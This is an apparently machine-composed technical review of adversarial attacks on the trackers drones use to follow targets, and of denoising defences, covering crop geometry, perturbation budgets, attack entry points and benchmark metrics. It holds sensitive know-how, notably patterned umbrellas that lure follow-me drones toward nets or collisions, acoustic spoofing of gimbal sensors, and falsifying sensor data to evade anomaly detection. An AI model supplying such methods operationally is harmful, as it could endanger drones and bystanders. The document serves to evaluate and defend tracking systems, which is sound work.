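# Adversarial attacks on the onboard trackers drones use to follow a target, and denoising defences against them

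## How a drone follows a target with an onboard tracker

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video, given only a box around it in the first frame. Drones use it to keep a car, a boat or a person in view, for example in traffic monitoring, public safety work and filming. The program that does this, called a tracker, receives the first box and outputs a new one for every later frame. Most trackers in current research are small neural networks that run on a computer aboard the drone, where power is limited.

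It is well documented that an attacker can make networks of this kind give wrong answers with computed pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Several research groups have made trackers lose their target this way. One proposed defence is a second network that cleans every image before the tracker receives it. Both the attacks and this defence act on a small crop of the video frame, so it helps to know how the tracker makes and uses that crop.

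### The tracking loop

A tracker does not process the whole frame. It keeps one crop of the target from the first frame, the template, and compares it with a crop of the current frame, the search region, which surrounds the target's last known position. Siamese trackers do this in the plainest way: they pass both crops through the same network and compare the features that come out. *CMDN* (2024), a paper on a denoising defence for drones, sets out the comparison in detail. With the cropping added, one pass goes like this:

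1. The program cuts the search region from the new frame, centred on the last box, and resizes it to a fixed number of pixels.
2. The network's main part, the backbone, turns template and search region into feature maps, grids of numbers in which each cell describes one patch of the image.
3. The tracker slides the template's features over those of the search region and computes at each position how similar the two are.
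4. From this similarity map, one branch of the network computes the classification map, which scores how likely each position is to be the target. Another computes the regression map: four numbers per position, two that shift the box there and two that resize it.
5. The tracker ranks the candidate boxes by score and reports the best one.
6. That box fixes the centre and the size of the next crop, and the loop starts again.

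Step 5 usually also includes a weighting that favours the centre of the crop, on the assumption that targets move little between two frames. *Learning an Adaptive and View-Invariant Vision Transformer for Real-Time UAV Tracking* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the classification map by a bell-shaped weighting of this kind and describes this as common practice (UAV, unmanned aerial vehicle, is the literature's term for a drone). The weighting helps the tracker ignore a similar car at the edge of the crop. After a wrong box, however, it favours the wrong place, because the crop is now centred there.

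The tracker positions each crop using the box from the previous frame, without checking that box first. If the box in frame 40 is ten pixels too far left, so is the crop for frame 41. A good comparison in frame 41 corrects the error, because the target is still inside the crop, but another bad one moves the crop further away. Once the target is outside the crop, no comparison can find it, and the tracker still returns its highest-scoring position, which may be a piece of road. *Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds an attack around this. Its training objective rewards boxes that shrink and centres that drift, so that errors in position and scale accumulate from frame to frame.

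A tracker can recover from a brief failure. *Siamese Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2022), a review, includes six tests on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, connected to a flight controller by a serial link. The two trackers tested kept the box's centre within 20 pixels of the target's true centre except while something hid the target, and they caught up with it afterwards. An attacker who alters the search region therefore has to keep the error going until the target leaves the crop, or cause one very large error.

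### The crop for a 15-pixel target

How large an error that takes depends on the size of the crop. Most Siamese trackers follow a convention that goes back to SiamFC, the 2016 tracker that started the family. For a box of width $w$ and height $h$, the program adds a context margin $p = (w+h)/2$ to each dimension and takes a square of the same area, with side

$$A = \sqrt{(w+p)(h+p)}.$$

The tracking program resizes a template crop of side $A$ to 127 × 127 pixels. It also resizes a search region of side $A \times 255/127$, roughly $2A$, to 255 × 255 pixels.

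A target such as a car seen from a fair altitude might measure 15 by 15 pixels. The margin is 15, so $A = \sqrt{30 \times 30} = 30$. The search region is then $30 \times 255/127 \approx 60$ pixels wide, and the program enlarges it by a factor of about 4.2 to reach 255. The car is about 64 pixels wide in the network's input, but the enlargement adds no detail, because the 65,000 or so input pixels are interpolated from about 3,600 camera pixels.

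This crop extends only 30 pixels from its centre in each direction, a little over 2% of the width of a 1,280-pixel frame, so an error of two car widths puts the target's centre outside it. Errors in the size of the box also do harm. If the tracker reports a box of 10 × 10 pixels around the same car, the next search region is only 40 pixels wide, and the car fills about 95 pixels of the input, about 1.5 times its size in the template. The tracker then has a smaller area to search, and the difference in scale makes the car harder to match. A box that swells to 30 × 30 doubles the search region to 120 pixels and shrinks the car in the input to about 32. Many trackers therefore damp changes in box size between frames, which slows the growth of these errors but does not prevent it.

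### The tracker families

Three kinds of tracker have served on drones. They differ in how they do step 3, and in what that costs.

Correlation-filter trackers, the oldest kind, learn a filter that responds strongly at the target's position. Most rely on hand-designed image features. They need no graphics processor. KCF, one of the simplest, runs at more than 600 frames per second on an ordinary desktop processor, but it often loses its target.

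Siamese trackers replace the hand-designed features with learned ones. SiamRPN++ uses a deep backbone and compares the template with the search region channel by channel. Both Fu and colleagues and *CMDN* trained their networks on it. It is computationally heavy for a drone, and *How Far are Modern Trackers from UAV-Anti-UAV?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 35 frames per second. SiamAPN and HiFT are lighter designs aimed at aircraft. Earlier trackers placed a set of preset boxes, called anchors, at every point of the feature map. SiamAPN, introduced in *Siamese Anchor Proposal Network for High-Speed Aerial Tracking* (2020), computes a single anchor per point to suit the image. *HiFT* (2021) uses a small transformer to fuse coarse feature maps, which represent what a region contains, with finer ones that preserve its position.

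Vision transformers extract features and compare the template with the search region in the same layers. The network cuts both crops into patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, or token, and puts all the tokens into one sequence. In each layer, or block, every token draws information from every other token, so the template and search region are compared repeatedly. Wu and colleagues use a template of 128 × 128 pixels and a search region of 256 × 256, which give 64 and 256 tokens. The network then outputs a score map, an offset map and a size map. The tracker takes the position with the highest score, shifts it by the offset there and reads the box's width and height from the size map.

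In *Similarity-Guided Layer-Adaptive Vision Transformer for UAV Tracking*, Xue, Zhong and colleagues (2025) judge complete vision transformers too cumbersome for drones. Recent designs skip layers for this reason. AVTrack, by Wu and colleagues, always runs its first few blocks, because otherwise the template and search region would never interact, and then decides for each later block whether the current input needs it. SGLATrack, by Xue and colleagues, runs the early blocks and picks one of the rest. LGTrack, from *Layer-Guided UAV Tracking* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, February 2026), also picks one late block. It always runs the first eight of its 12 blocks, and a small module chooses one of the last four.

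Wu and colleagues ran the official code of trackers from all three families on one desktop computer with an Nvidia TitanX graphics card. They also ran some of the trackers on the Jetson AGX Xavier. The accuracy figures below are averages over five sets of drone videos. Precision is roughly how often the centre of the tracker's box lands near the centre of the true box, and success is how well the two boxes overlap.

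| Tracker | Family | Precision (%) | Success (%) | Desktop (frames/s) | Jetson AGX Xavier (frames/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCF | correlation filter | 53.1 | 31.6 | 622.5 (no graphics card) | – |
| RACF | correlation filter | 74.6 | 51.2 | 35.6 (no graphics card) | – |
| SiamAPN | Siamese | 76.7 | 56.6 | 194.4 | 35.2 |
| HiFT | Siamese | 74.2 | 55.1 | 160.3 | 35.6 |
| AVTrack | layer-skipping transformer | 84.1 | 64.4 | 256.8 | 42.3 |

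The last column matters most to anyone who wants to put another network in front of the tracker. AVTrack is a third faster than SiamAPN on the desktop but only a fifth faster on the Jetson, although it needs between 1 and 2.4 billion arithmetic operations per frame and SiamAPN needs 7.9 billion. Operation counts are therefore a poor guide to onboard speed. On the Jetson, AVTrack runs at 42.3 frames per second, or about 24 milliseconds per frame. With a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds (30 frames per second), AVTrack leaves just under 10 milliseconds per frame for other processing, and SiamAPN leaves about 5.

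Newer transformers perform similarly. On the TitanX, Zhou and colleagues measured 258.7 frames per second for LGTrack and 260.3 for AVTrack, both with a mean precision of 83.7% over three sets of videos. ORTrack, a 2025 transformer that uses a smaller network to save time, reached 292.3 frames per second at 83.4%. Zhang and colleagues list SGLATrack at 225 frames per second, but speeds can be compared only within one table. Their list gives 130 for HiFT, which ran at 160 in the test by Wu and colleagues.

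Reported accuracy also varies between papers. On UAVDT, a set of traffic videos, Zhou and colleagues report 82.8% precision for LGTrack. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, an August 2026 paper by Liang, Wu and colleagues on attacking layer-skipping trackers, reports 80.5% for the same tracker on the same videos with no attack. That 2.3-point gap is wider than the one between LGTrack and AVTrack in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, so a difference of two points between trackers, or between a tracker with and without a defence, means little unless one team measured both.

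### Small targets and changing viewpoints

All of these trackers rely on comparison with a template from the first frame, which is difficult in drone footage even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues class a target as small if it covers less than 1% of the frame and averages less than 22 pixels on a side. The 15-pixel car is well under that and covers only 225 pixels. After enlargement it spans about four by four patches of a transformer's input, with little texture to tell one car from another. The context margin also means that a square target fills only a quarter of the template crop. The rest is background, which changes as the car moves.

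Speed makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues define fast motion as an object moving by more than its own size. For this car, that threshold is 15 pixels, half the distance to the edge of the search region. A sharp turn of the drone can shift the car that far in the image even when the car is standing still.

A change of viewpoint also makes matching harder, because the target no longer resembles the template. A car first seen from behind may show only its roof a few seconds later. The similarity score at the correct position then falls, while another car's score may not. To counter this, Wu and colleagues train AVTrack to maximise the information shared between the features of the template and those of the target in a later view. On the UAV123 videos with viewpoint changes, its precision was 1.0 point higher than the runner-up's, a modest gain. They also show that it still fails on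 targets that are fully hidden, extremely small or similar to their surroundings, and they attribute the last two failures to coarse features and weak contrast.

Training helps more with occlusion. Zhou and colleagues blank out random parts of the template during training, mostly near the target's centre, and teach the network to produce the same features anyway. This alone raised precision on UAVDT from 78.6% to 83.4%. The training prepares the network for missing parts of the target, but does not expose it to changes computed to mislead it.

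### Perturbations, their budget and the attacker's knowledge

An adversarial perturbation is such a change: a pattern $\delta$, added to the image, that an attacker has chosen to make the network's output as wrong as possible. Liang and colleagues write the standard form for a tracker as

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(z,\, s_t + \delta),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| \le \epsilon.$$

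Here $z$ is the template, $s_t$ the search region in frame $t$, $F$ the tracker, $y_t$ the true box and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the tracker's error. An attacker in the field does not know the true box, so RTAA, an attack from the wider tracking literature, replaces it with pseudo-labels derived from the tracker's own output.

The bound $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any pixel, as a share of the full brightness range. Liang and colleagues set it to 0.025. An ordinary image has grey levels from 0 to 255, and $0.025 \times 255 \approx 6.4$, so a pixel may change by about 6 levels, for example from 120 to anywhere between 114 and 126. Most of the attacks they compare against had a budget of 3.1%, or 8 levels. Some attackers discourage visible changes without setting a fixed limit. Fu and colleagues, for example, add a penalty to their training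 objective for the difference between the clean and altered crops, which keeps the overall change small but allows a few pixels to change a lot. A claim that a perturbation is imperceptible is therefore more informative when it includes the largest change to any pixel.

Random noise does little damage to a tracker. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it lowered AVTrack's precision on DTB70, a set of 70 drone videos, from 84.3% to 82.3%, while FGSM, one of the simplest computed attacks, lowered it to 53.3%. FGSM uses the gradient of the network's error to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then moves each pixel one step in that direction.

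Computing that gradient requires the network's structure and weights. Researchers call this a white-box attack. A black-box attacker sees only the tracker's output. IoU Attack works under this restriction by trying changes, observing how far the predicted box moves, and keeping the direction that moves it most. Many real attackers would fall between the two, with a copy of some tracker but not the one on the drone. Fu and colleagues tested such a case by training their attack against SiamRPN++ alone and then using it on six other trackers, including SiamAPN and HiFT. The precision of those trackers also fell significantly.

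Attacks also differ in when the attacker does the computing. An iterative attack optimises a new perturbation while the video runs, with many passes through a tracker for each frame. A perturbation generator is a network that the attacker trains beforehand and that produces the pattern in a single pass. Liang and colleagues found that AVTrack ran at 79.5 frames per second alone and 62.5 with their own generator in front, so the attack added about 3.4 milliseconds per frame. With RTAA, which is iterative, it ran at 4.6 frames per second, or more than 200 milliseconds per frame. On a recorded benchmark video, this delay doesn't hinder the attacker, because the next frame isn't processed until the attack finishes. A live camera at 30 frames per second would have delivered six more frames in that time.

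## Deciding where an attacker could change the image

An attack fast enough for live video still has to get its changes into the picture. An attacker could make them at several points between the scene and the tracker: an object in view, the camera and the gimbal that steadies it, the radio link (on drones that send their video to the ground for tracking), the full frame in the computer's memory, or the enlarged search region inside the tracker. Placing an object in view requires little access but gives only rough control over the pixels, while changing the search region gives exact control but requires the attacker to already be inside the drone's software.

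### An object in the scene

Putting an object in front of the camera requires the least access, because the attacker never has to touch the drone. However, the object must work from many distances and angles and in varying light. A change of 6 grey levels would hardly survive those conditions, so physical patterns tend to be bold and visible. Earlier attacks on trackers used television screens, sheets of printed paper and projectors. In *FlyTrap*, a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security symposium, Xie, Fakih and colleagues argue that none of these works well against a drone outdoors, because paper is barely visible from the air, a screen is awkward to carry, and a projector needs a flat surface nearby and the right light.

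One attack uses an umbrella with a computed pattern, which the person being followed opens towards the drone to pull it closer. A typical follow-me drone estimates its distance from the size of the tracker's box. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward until the box returns to its old size. The pattern makes the tracker shrink its box onto a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches and may come within reach of a net gun or collide with the umbrella.

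Xie and colleagues designed the patterns with full knowledge of the tracker, which they think an attacker could gain by buying the same drone and reverse-engineering it. They then tested the umbrellas on three commercial drones without such knowledge of their trackers, with ten flights per drone. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, the range they assume for a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%. It never came within half a metre, the distance they counted as a crash. The much lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which follow from about 2 metres by default, came that close in 60% and 80% of flights.

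With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The paper also reports 100% success rates, but these come from a different experiment, in which a person carried the drone along the ground by hand and moved it forward until the box had regained its size. Those runs started 6 to 12 metres away, so some began inside the 9 metres that counted as success.

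It is also unclear how much of the effect on the commercial drones came from the computed part of the pattern. Only one of the umbrellas worked on them, and its pattern looks like a standing person. Xie and colleagues believe this resemblance lets it work on trackers it was not computed for. But a tracker following a person may simply have found a small picture of one. The video tests also suggest this. Each pattern's score was the share of frames in which the box shrank onto the umbrella, averaged over several thresholds. The successful pattern scored 42.0% against MixFormer, the transformer tracker it was computed for, while a plain photograph of the target, printed at the best size, scored 46.3%. A more elaborate pattern reached 78.7%, but patterns of that type averaged only 4.0% on trackers they were not computed for.

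The flights are good evidence that a picture on an umbrella can lure a follow-me drone on sale today, but weaker evidence that the picture has to be adversarial. They also have little bearing on a denoising preprocessor, because the umbrella is a real object with a strong pattern, and training a network on faint pixel changes does not prepare it to remove that pattern.

### The camera and its gimbal

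An attacker can also disturb the camera from outside. *See No Evil* (2025), which studies trackers that follow objects from a description in words, explains that sound can shake the camera's motion sensors and blur the image, while electromagnetic interference can add patterned noise. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the tracker completely and has a mathematical model of how the sensor responds, which is a lot to expect of an attacker in the field.

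*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses sound against the gimbal and requires no knowledge of the tracker's code. The sound corrupts the readings of the gimbal's motion sensor, so the stabiliser corrects for a movement that never took place and the camera swings away from the target. If the attacker has placed another person or car nearby, the tracker may lock onto that one, because the tracking loop assumes that targets move little between frames. Every pixel in the resulting video is genuine, so a denoising preprocessor has nothing to remove.

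The attacker must own an identical gimbal to measure beforehand. During the attack, they must know where the drone, the target and the decoy are and which way the camera points. They must also get the sound to the gimbal. Li and colleagues write that the most reliable way is to fix a device to the drone, which someone posing as a maintenance technician could do.

In simulation, with five trackers and two commercial gimbals, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost every target in another 18.6%. For the physical tests, the paper leads with a 95.5% success rate, which counts both outcomes as successes. That figure pools 110 trials, 100 with the drone on a bench and ten in flight. In the flight trials, the drone hovered at about 5 metres with the device attached to its gimbal. Its built-in tracker failed in some way in eight of the ten, including six in which it switched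 targets.

Li and colleagues ran contact-free bench tests with a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the gimbal, and concluded that an attacker does not need physical access to the drone. But getting that near a drone in the air almost amounts to physical access. The researchers cite other methods that might reach beyond 100 metres but did not test them. On present evidence, the exposed drones are those that a stranger could have handled before take-off.

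In simulations with pedestrians as targets, switching became much rarer when the drone flew at 20 metres instead of 10, because the trackers more often lost track altogether. Raising the camera's frame rate from 30 to 60 frames per second also weakened the attack, since the same swing moves the picture less between frames. DaSiamRPN, a Siamese tracker trained to ignore lookalikes, switched more often than the plain version. Li and colleagues left out transformer trackers as too slow for onboard use, so the attack's effect on the newest drone trackers is unknown. AVTrack runs at 42 frames per second on a Jetson, which suggests that transformer trackers can be fast enough.

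Conditions outside the laboratory can sometimes help the attacker. *WIP: Hijacking Attacks on UAV Follow-Me Systems in Realistic Scenarios*, an earlier work-in-progress paper by the same group, reports that exploiting inaccurate sensors and an unstable gimbal raised the success rate of existing tracking attacks on a follow-me drone from 47% to 95%.

### The video link

If the tracker runs aboard the drone, its images never cross the radio link, so a tester can rule out the link as an entry point. The link matters when a ground computer does the tracking. The attacker then has to get between the drone and the ground station and alter the image stream in transit. The survey *Fast, Reliable, and Secure Drone Communication* (2021) describes how weak encryption on a Wi-Fi link makes this possible.

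*Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a test on a DJI Tello, a miniature drone, which followed a bottle while connected to a desktop computer over Wi-Fi. After ten minutes of training during the run, the attack used altered images to shift the tracker's box until the drone crashed. This was a single crash of one drone, and the test does not show how hard it would be to break into the Wi-Fi link.

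An attacker on the link also has better options than faint noise. The 2021 survey describes how IBM researchers took over a police quadcopter by attacking its link and sending it their own commands. Even an attacker who can change only the data might do better with a false scene. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) note that most drones compare their movements with GPS and inertial readings. If a perturbed image makes a drone veer off, the readings do not fit, and an anomaly detector can raise an alarm. Their attacker therefore renders images in which the followed vehicle stands slightly to one side, lets the displacement grow only as fast as the drone's physics allows, and falsifies the other sensor readings to match. They tested this only in a simulator, where the drone followed a printed marker with a correlation filter, not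 a neural tracker.

Video on a link is normally compressed, so a faint perturbation that an attacker computes on clean frames may also lose some of its effect when the link encodes the video again. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists JPEG compression among the filters that defenders use to suppress fine-grained perturbations.

### Inside the drone's computer

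To change the full frame in memory, an attacker needs code running between the camera and the tracker, for instance in a compromised camera driver. According to Fu and colleagues, SPARK, an iterative attack from the wider tracking literature, works on original frames. The digital version of the attack in *See No Evil* also adds its perturbation to the frames. The tracker then crops and resizes the frame, so when the target is small, only a tiny part of the altered frame reaches the network.

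To change the search region, an attacker needs access to the tracking program between the step that enlarges the crop and the first layer of the network. The best-known attacks on drone trackers assume this access. Ad2Attack, by Fu and colleagues, rebuilds the search region at 255 × 255 pixels, the size the network takes as input. The path-inversion attack by Liang and colleagues adds its perturbation to the search region just before the tracker cuts it into patches.

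Fu and colleagues say they altered the crop rather than the whole frame because processing it takes less computation and the change is less noticeable. They do not claim that an attacker could reach the crop more easily. In their "real-world test" on a Jetson AGX Xavier, they altered the search region in software, with the attack and the tracker running on the same computer. Readers should check what a paper means by a phrase like "real-world test". Liang and colleagues warn of collisions in high-speed flight, but an attacker would need access to the tracker's input to cause them this way.

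### Pixels that the camera never delivered

The entry point also changes how much the attacker can do within the same perturbation budget. With the 15-pixel car as the target, an attacker in the search region can set all 255 × 255 input pixels independently. An attacker on the link or in the full frame controls only the roughly 60 × 60 camera pixels that are enlarged to fill that region, about one eighteenth as many. An attacker in the scene controls fewer still, because the object covers only part of the crop.

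For a square target of side $w$, the ratio of input pixels to camera pixels is $(127/2w)^2$, so it depends strongly on the size of the target:

| Target in the frame (pixels) | Search region in the frame (pixels) | Free pixels in the enlarged crop per camera pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 40 × 40 | 40 |
| 15 × 15 | 60 × 60 | 18 |
| 30 × 30 | 120 × 120 | 4.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 257 × 257 | 1 |

The extra freedom can only help the attacker. Write $R$ for the enlargement, $s$ for the clean search region after enlargement and $\mathcal{L}$ for the tracker's error. A change $\delta_c$ to the camera pixels reaches the network as $R\delta_c$. With linear interpolation every input pixel is a weighted average of neighbouring camera pixels, so if no camera pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, no input pixel does either. Every perturbation open to the attacker in the frame is therefore also open to the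 attacker in the search region, and

$$\max_{|\delta_c|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(s + R\,\delta_c) \;\le\; \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(s + \delta).$$

The reverse does not hold, because each camera pixel spreads over roughly four by four input pixels, and an attacker who changes the frame cannot make a pattern that alternates from one input pixel to the next. If an attack relies on such fine patterns, testing it in the search region overstates what the same attacker could do from the frame or the link, though the inequality does not give the size of the overstatement. The difference in pixel count disappears for targets of 64 pixels or more, so the problem is worst for the small targets typical of drone footage.

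A tester can measure how much of a perturbation's effect survives resizing by shrinking the perturbed search region to its size in the camera frame, enlarging it again and running the tracker on the result. Fine patterns will largely average out. The test needs a control because resizing also blurs a clean image, but the blur seems to do little harm. When Fu and colleagues did something similar to clean search regions, SiamAPN's precision on UAVDT fell from 71.0% to 69.4%. A stricter test lets the attacker compute the camera-frame perturbation $\delta_c$ directly, with the enlargement as part of the calculation. An attacker who knows about the resizing will do this, and a pattern computed for 60 × 60 pixels should lose much less of its effect than one computed for 255 × 255 and then shrunk.

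### Why perturb pixels with access to memory?

One objection to attacks on the search region is that anyone who can write to the tracker's memory between two lines of its code could also overwrite the box it reports and send the drone anywhere, without training a network. Making the perturbations invisible to humans is also of little use there, because no human looks at the enlarged crop. Xie and colleagues raise a milder form of this objection, writing that digital perturbation attacks often lack physical feasibility.

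These attacks are usually justified as worst-case tests of the network. The researcher gives the attacker the best possible position, without expecting a real attacker to have it, to find out how easily the tracker's output can change. This justification is reasonable within limits. If a tracker with a denoising preprocessor kept its target under the strongest possible attack in the search region, the inequality above would guarantee the same result against attackers in the frame or on the link with the same budget. But a published attack is only one attempt at the strongest possible attack, so a preprocessor that withstands Ad2Attack might still fail against a stronger one.

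If a tracker fails when someone alters its search region, its network has a weakness, but this doesn't show that the tracker is at risk in the field. Whether anyone can exploit the weakness depends on access that the test assumes. In a few intermediate cases, such as a compromised camera driver, the attacker can write frames but cannot change the tracker's output. The right test for these cases alters the full frame and leaves the tracker's own cropping and resizing in place.

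To evaluate a particular drone, it makes sense to run the same attack on both the search region and the frame, with the same budget. The search-region result is the one to compare with published figures, while the frame result is closer to what an intruder in the camera software could achieve. The two may differ a good deal on targets of 15 pixels.

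## Choosing the trackers, benchmarks and measures for a test

A tester has to choose the videos, the tracker to attack and a way to score its boxes. Some of these choices can hide most of an attack's effect on a small target. Most tests use recorded drone videos labelled with the target's true box in each frame. The tracker receives the first box and runs to the end of the video without correction, a procedure called one-pass evaluation, and a script then compares its boxes with the true ones.

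### The aerial benchmarks

Six video datasets recur in the literature. Liang and colleagues attacked trackers on all six. Fu and colleagues tested Ad2Attack on three of them, UAV123, UAVDT and UAVTrack112. Jia, Li and colleagues tested a denoising preprocessor on the same three in *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*.

Most benchmarks label each video, or sequence, with the difficulties it contains, called attributes. The table shows how many sequences have each of the labels most relevant to drones. The lengths come from Zhang and colleagues. The label counts for UAV123 and DTB70 come from *Benchmarking Deep Trackers on Aerial Videos* (2021), which left out seven synthetic clips in UAV123. The counts for UAVDT come from *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (2018), by Du, Qi and colleagues, which introduced that benchmark.

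| Benchmark | Sequences | Mean length (frames) | Small target | Camera motion | Changing view of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV123 | 123 | 915 | 48 | 64 | 55 |
| UAVDT | 50 | 742 | 23 | 30 (rotation) | 32 (object rotation) |
| DTB70 | 70 | 225 | – | 41 (fast motion) | 6 (out-of-plane rotation) |

UAV123 is the most general of the three. Its targets fall into nine categories. *Visual Object Tracking with Discriminative Filters and Siamese Networks* (2021) gives its average frame size as 1231 × 699 pixels and its sequence lengths as 109 to 3,085 frames. Nearly half of the real clips show the target from changing viewpoints. But most of the footage comes from drones flying only 5 to 25 metres up, so a tester whose drone flies higher will also need other videos.

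UAV123@10fps is a copy of the same videos with frames removed, according to *A Benchmark and Simulator for UAV Tracking (Dataset)*, the download page from KAUST, the Saudi university that made the benchmark. The originals run at 30 frames per second and the copy at 10, so the target moves about three times as far between frames in the copy. A 15-pixel car that moved 6 pixels per frame now moves 18, which is more than halfway to the edge of its search region. This makes the set useful for testing fast motion, but an attack's success on both versions doesn't count as independent evidence, because they contain the same 123 scenes.

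UAVDT contains only vehicles, in frames of 1080 × 540 pixels, and is the best of the three for small targets. Du and colleagues sorted the footage into altitude bands of 10 to 30 metres, 30 to 70 metres and above 70 metres. In the highest band, the smallest vehicles cover 0.005% of the frame, or about 29 pixels, roughly a five-by-five patch. That figure is for all the footage, which is also used for detecting and counting vehicles, so the vehicles chosen as single targets may be larger.

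DTB70 is the best choice for testing camera motion. Its sequences average only 225 frames, or 7.5 seconds, which limits how long errors can accumulate. *Siamese Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, a review, describes UAVTrack112 as largely city scenes. VisDrone adds variety of scenes, but the name covers several yearly editions, so a score means little unless the edition is given. Liang and colleagues name the 2018 edition, while the review used the 2020 test set. Zhang and colleagues count 167 videos across VisDrone's training, validation and test parts, but researchers usually compare drone trackers on a test set of 35.

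### Target size, motion and viewpoint in the scores

The attack papers by Fu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues all report one score per benchmark in their main results and do not break it down by attribute. Readers cannot tell from such a score whether an attack works better on small cars than on large trucks, although an attacker working in the search region has far more freedom with small targets. The breakdown would take little work, because the evaluation script that KAUST distributes with UAV123 can already score trackers by attribute.

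One weakness of the labels is that benchmarks define them differently. *WebUAV-3M* (2022) labels a target as low-resolution if its box covers fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 × 20. *All-Day Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2021) sets the limit for its night-time videos at 20 pixels in total, probably meaning 20 on a side. It also counts a movement as fast if the target's centre shifts by more than 20 pixels between two frames. The rule Zhang and colleagues use depends on the target's size, so a car 15 pixels across that shifts by 18 pixels is fast by their rule but not by the night-time benchmark's.

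Attributes also overlap. Of the 23 UAVDT sequences with small targets, 14 also have camera rotation and 13 have blurred targets. If an attack does more damage on those 23 sequences, the targets' small size may not be the reason.

For a study of small targets, sorting sequences by the size of the first box is simpler than using the labels. Groups of below 20 pixels on a side, 20 to 64, and above 64 would suit the geometry of the crop. Above 64, the camera supplies at least as many pixels as the enlarged search region contains.

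### Precision and success

Two measures dominate. Precision depends on the distance between the centre of the predicted box, $(\hat{x}_i, \hat{y}_i)$, and that of the true box, $(x_i, y_i)$, in frame $i$:

$$e_i = \sqrt{(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[e_i \le 20].$$

$N$ is the number of frames, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The 20-pixel threshold is a convention.

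Success depends on overlap. For a predicted box $\hat{B}_i$ and a true box $B_i$, the overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, usually called intersection over union or IoU:

$$o_i = \frac{|\hat{B}_i \cap B_i|}{|\hat{B}_i \cup B_i|}, \qquad S(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[o_i > \tau], \qquad \text{success} = \int_0^1 S(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

$S(\tau)$ is the share of frames whose overlap exceeds the threshold $\tau$, and the success score is the area under that curve. This area equals the average overlap, because a frame with an overlap of 0.6 counts for every threshold from 0 to 0.6 and so contributes 0.6. Computed scores differ slightly from the average because evaluation scripts use a finite list of thresholds. Some papers instead report the share of frames above a single threshold such as 0.5, which is not comparable with the success score.

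The Ad2Attack paper swaps the definitions of precision and success rate, basing precision on overlap and success rate on centre error. The mistake seems to be confined to that sentence, so readers can rely on the column headings in the paper's results. On UAVDT without an attack, Fu and colleagues report 0.710 precision and 0.516 success for SiamAPN in the Ad2Attack paper. Jia and colleagues, who define both measures in the usual way, report 0.708 and 0.517.

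### An 18-pixel error on a 15-pixel car

The 20-pixel threshold is the same for every target, which makes precision far too lenient for small ones. If the tracker reports a box of the right size for the 15 × 15 car but places it 18 pixels too far to the right, the centre error is 18 pixels, so the frame counts as precise. But there is a 3-pixel gap between the car and the predicted box, so their overlap is zero.

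For a square target of side $w$ and a box of the same size shifted sideways by $d < w$, the overlap is $(w-d)/(w+d)$. The same 18-pixel error then gives:

| Target side (pixels) | Overlap | Error as a multiple of the target's side |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

All four count as precise. An 18-pixel error may be acceptable for steering the camera, since it is a small part of a 1,280-pixel frame and the car is still in view. But it is a bad sign for the tracking loop, because the car is now more than halfway to the edge of the next search region.

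In tests by Jia and colleagues, CSA, an attack that makes the tracker's box shrink, lowered SiamAPN's precision on UAVDT only from 0.708 to 0.680 but cut success by almost a quarter, from 0.517 to 0.397. A tester who looked only at precision would conclude that the attack had failed.

Normalised precision removes part of the problem by dividing the error by the size of the true box, with width $w_i$ and height $h_i$:

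$$e_i^{\text{norm}} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\hat{x}_i - x_i}{w_i}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\hat{y}_i - y_i}{h_i}\right)^2}.$$

The score is usually the area under a curve showing the share of frames with an error below each threshold from 0 to 0.5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The displaced box on the small car has an error of 1.2, so it fails at every threshold, while the same shift on a 100-pixel truck passes most of them. Researchers already use this measure on general tracking benchmarks but often omit it from aerial results. *Siamese Box Adaptive Network for Visual Tracking* (2020), for instance, reports normalised precision on LaSOT, a large set of general videos, but plain precision on UAV123.

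Normalised precision is less reliable for very small targets, where errors in the true boxes start to matter. One pixel of annotation error on a five-pixel vehicle is a normalised error of 0.2. Annotators do make such errors, and some boxes are only estimates. For the shakiest of the night-time videos, the researchers recorded a box every five frames and interpolated the rest. Normalised precision also ignores the size of the predicted box, so it would miss an attack that shrinks the box, much as plain precision does. This makes it a poor replacement for success. A sensible set is success, normalised precision and, for comparison with older papers, plain precision.

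### Time to failure

Precision and success average over the whole video, so they don't show when or how the tracker failed. Suppose two trackers each score 50% precision on a video of 900 frames. One loses the car at frame 450 and never finds it again. The other loses it fifteen times, for 30 frames each time, and always recovers. On a drone, the first failure ends the pursuit, while the second may only make the camera jerk.

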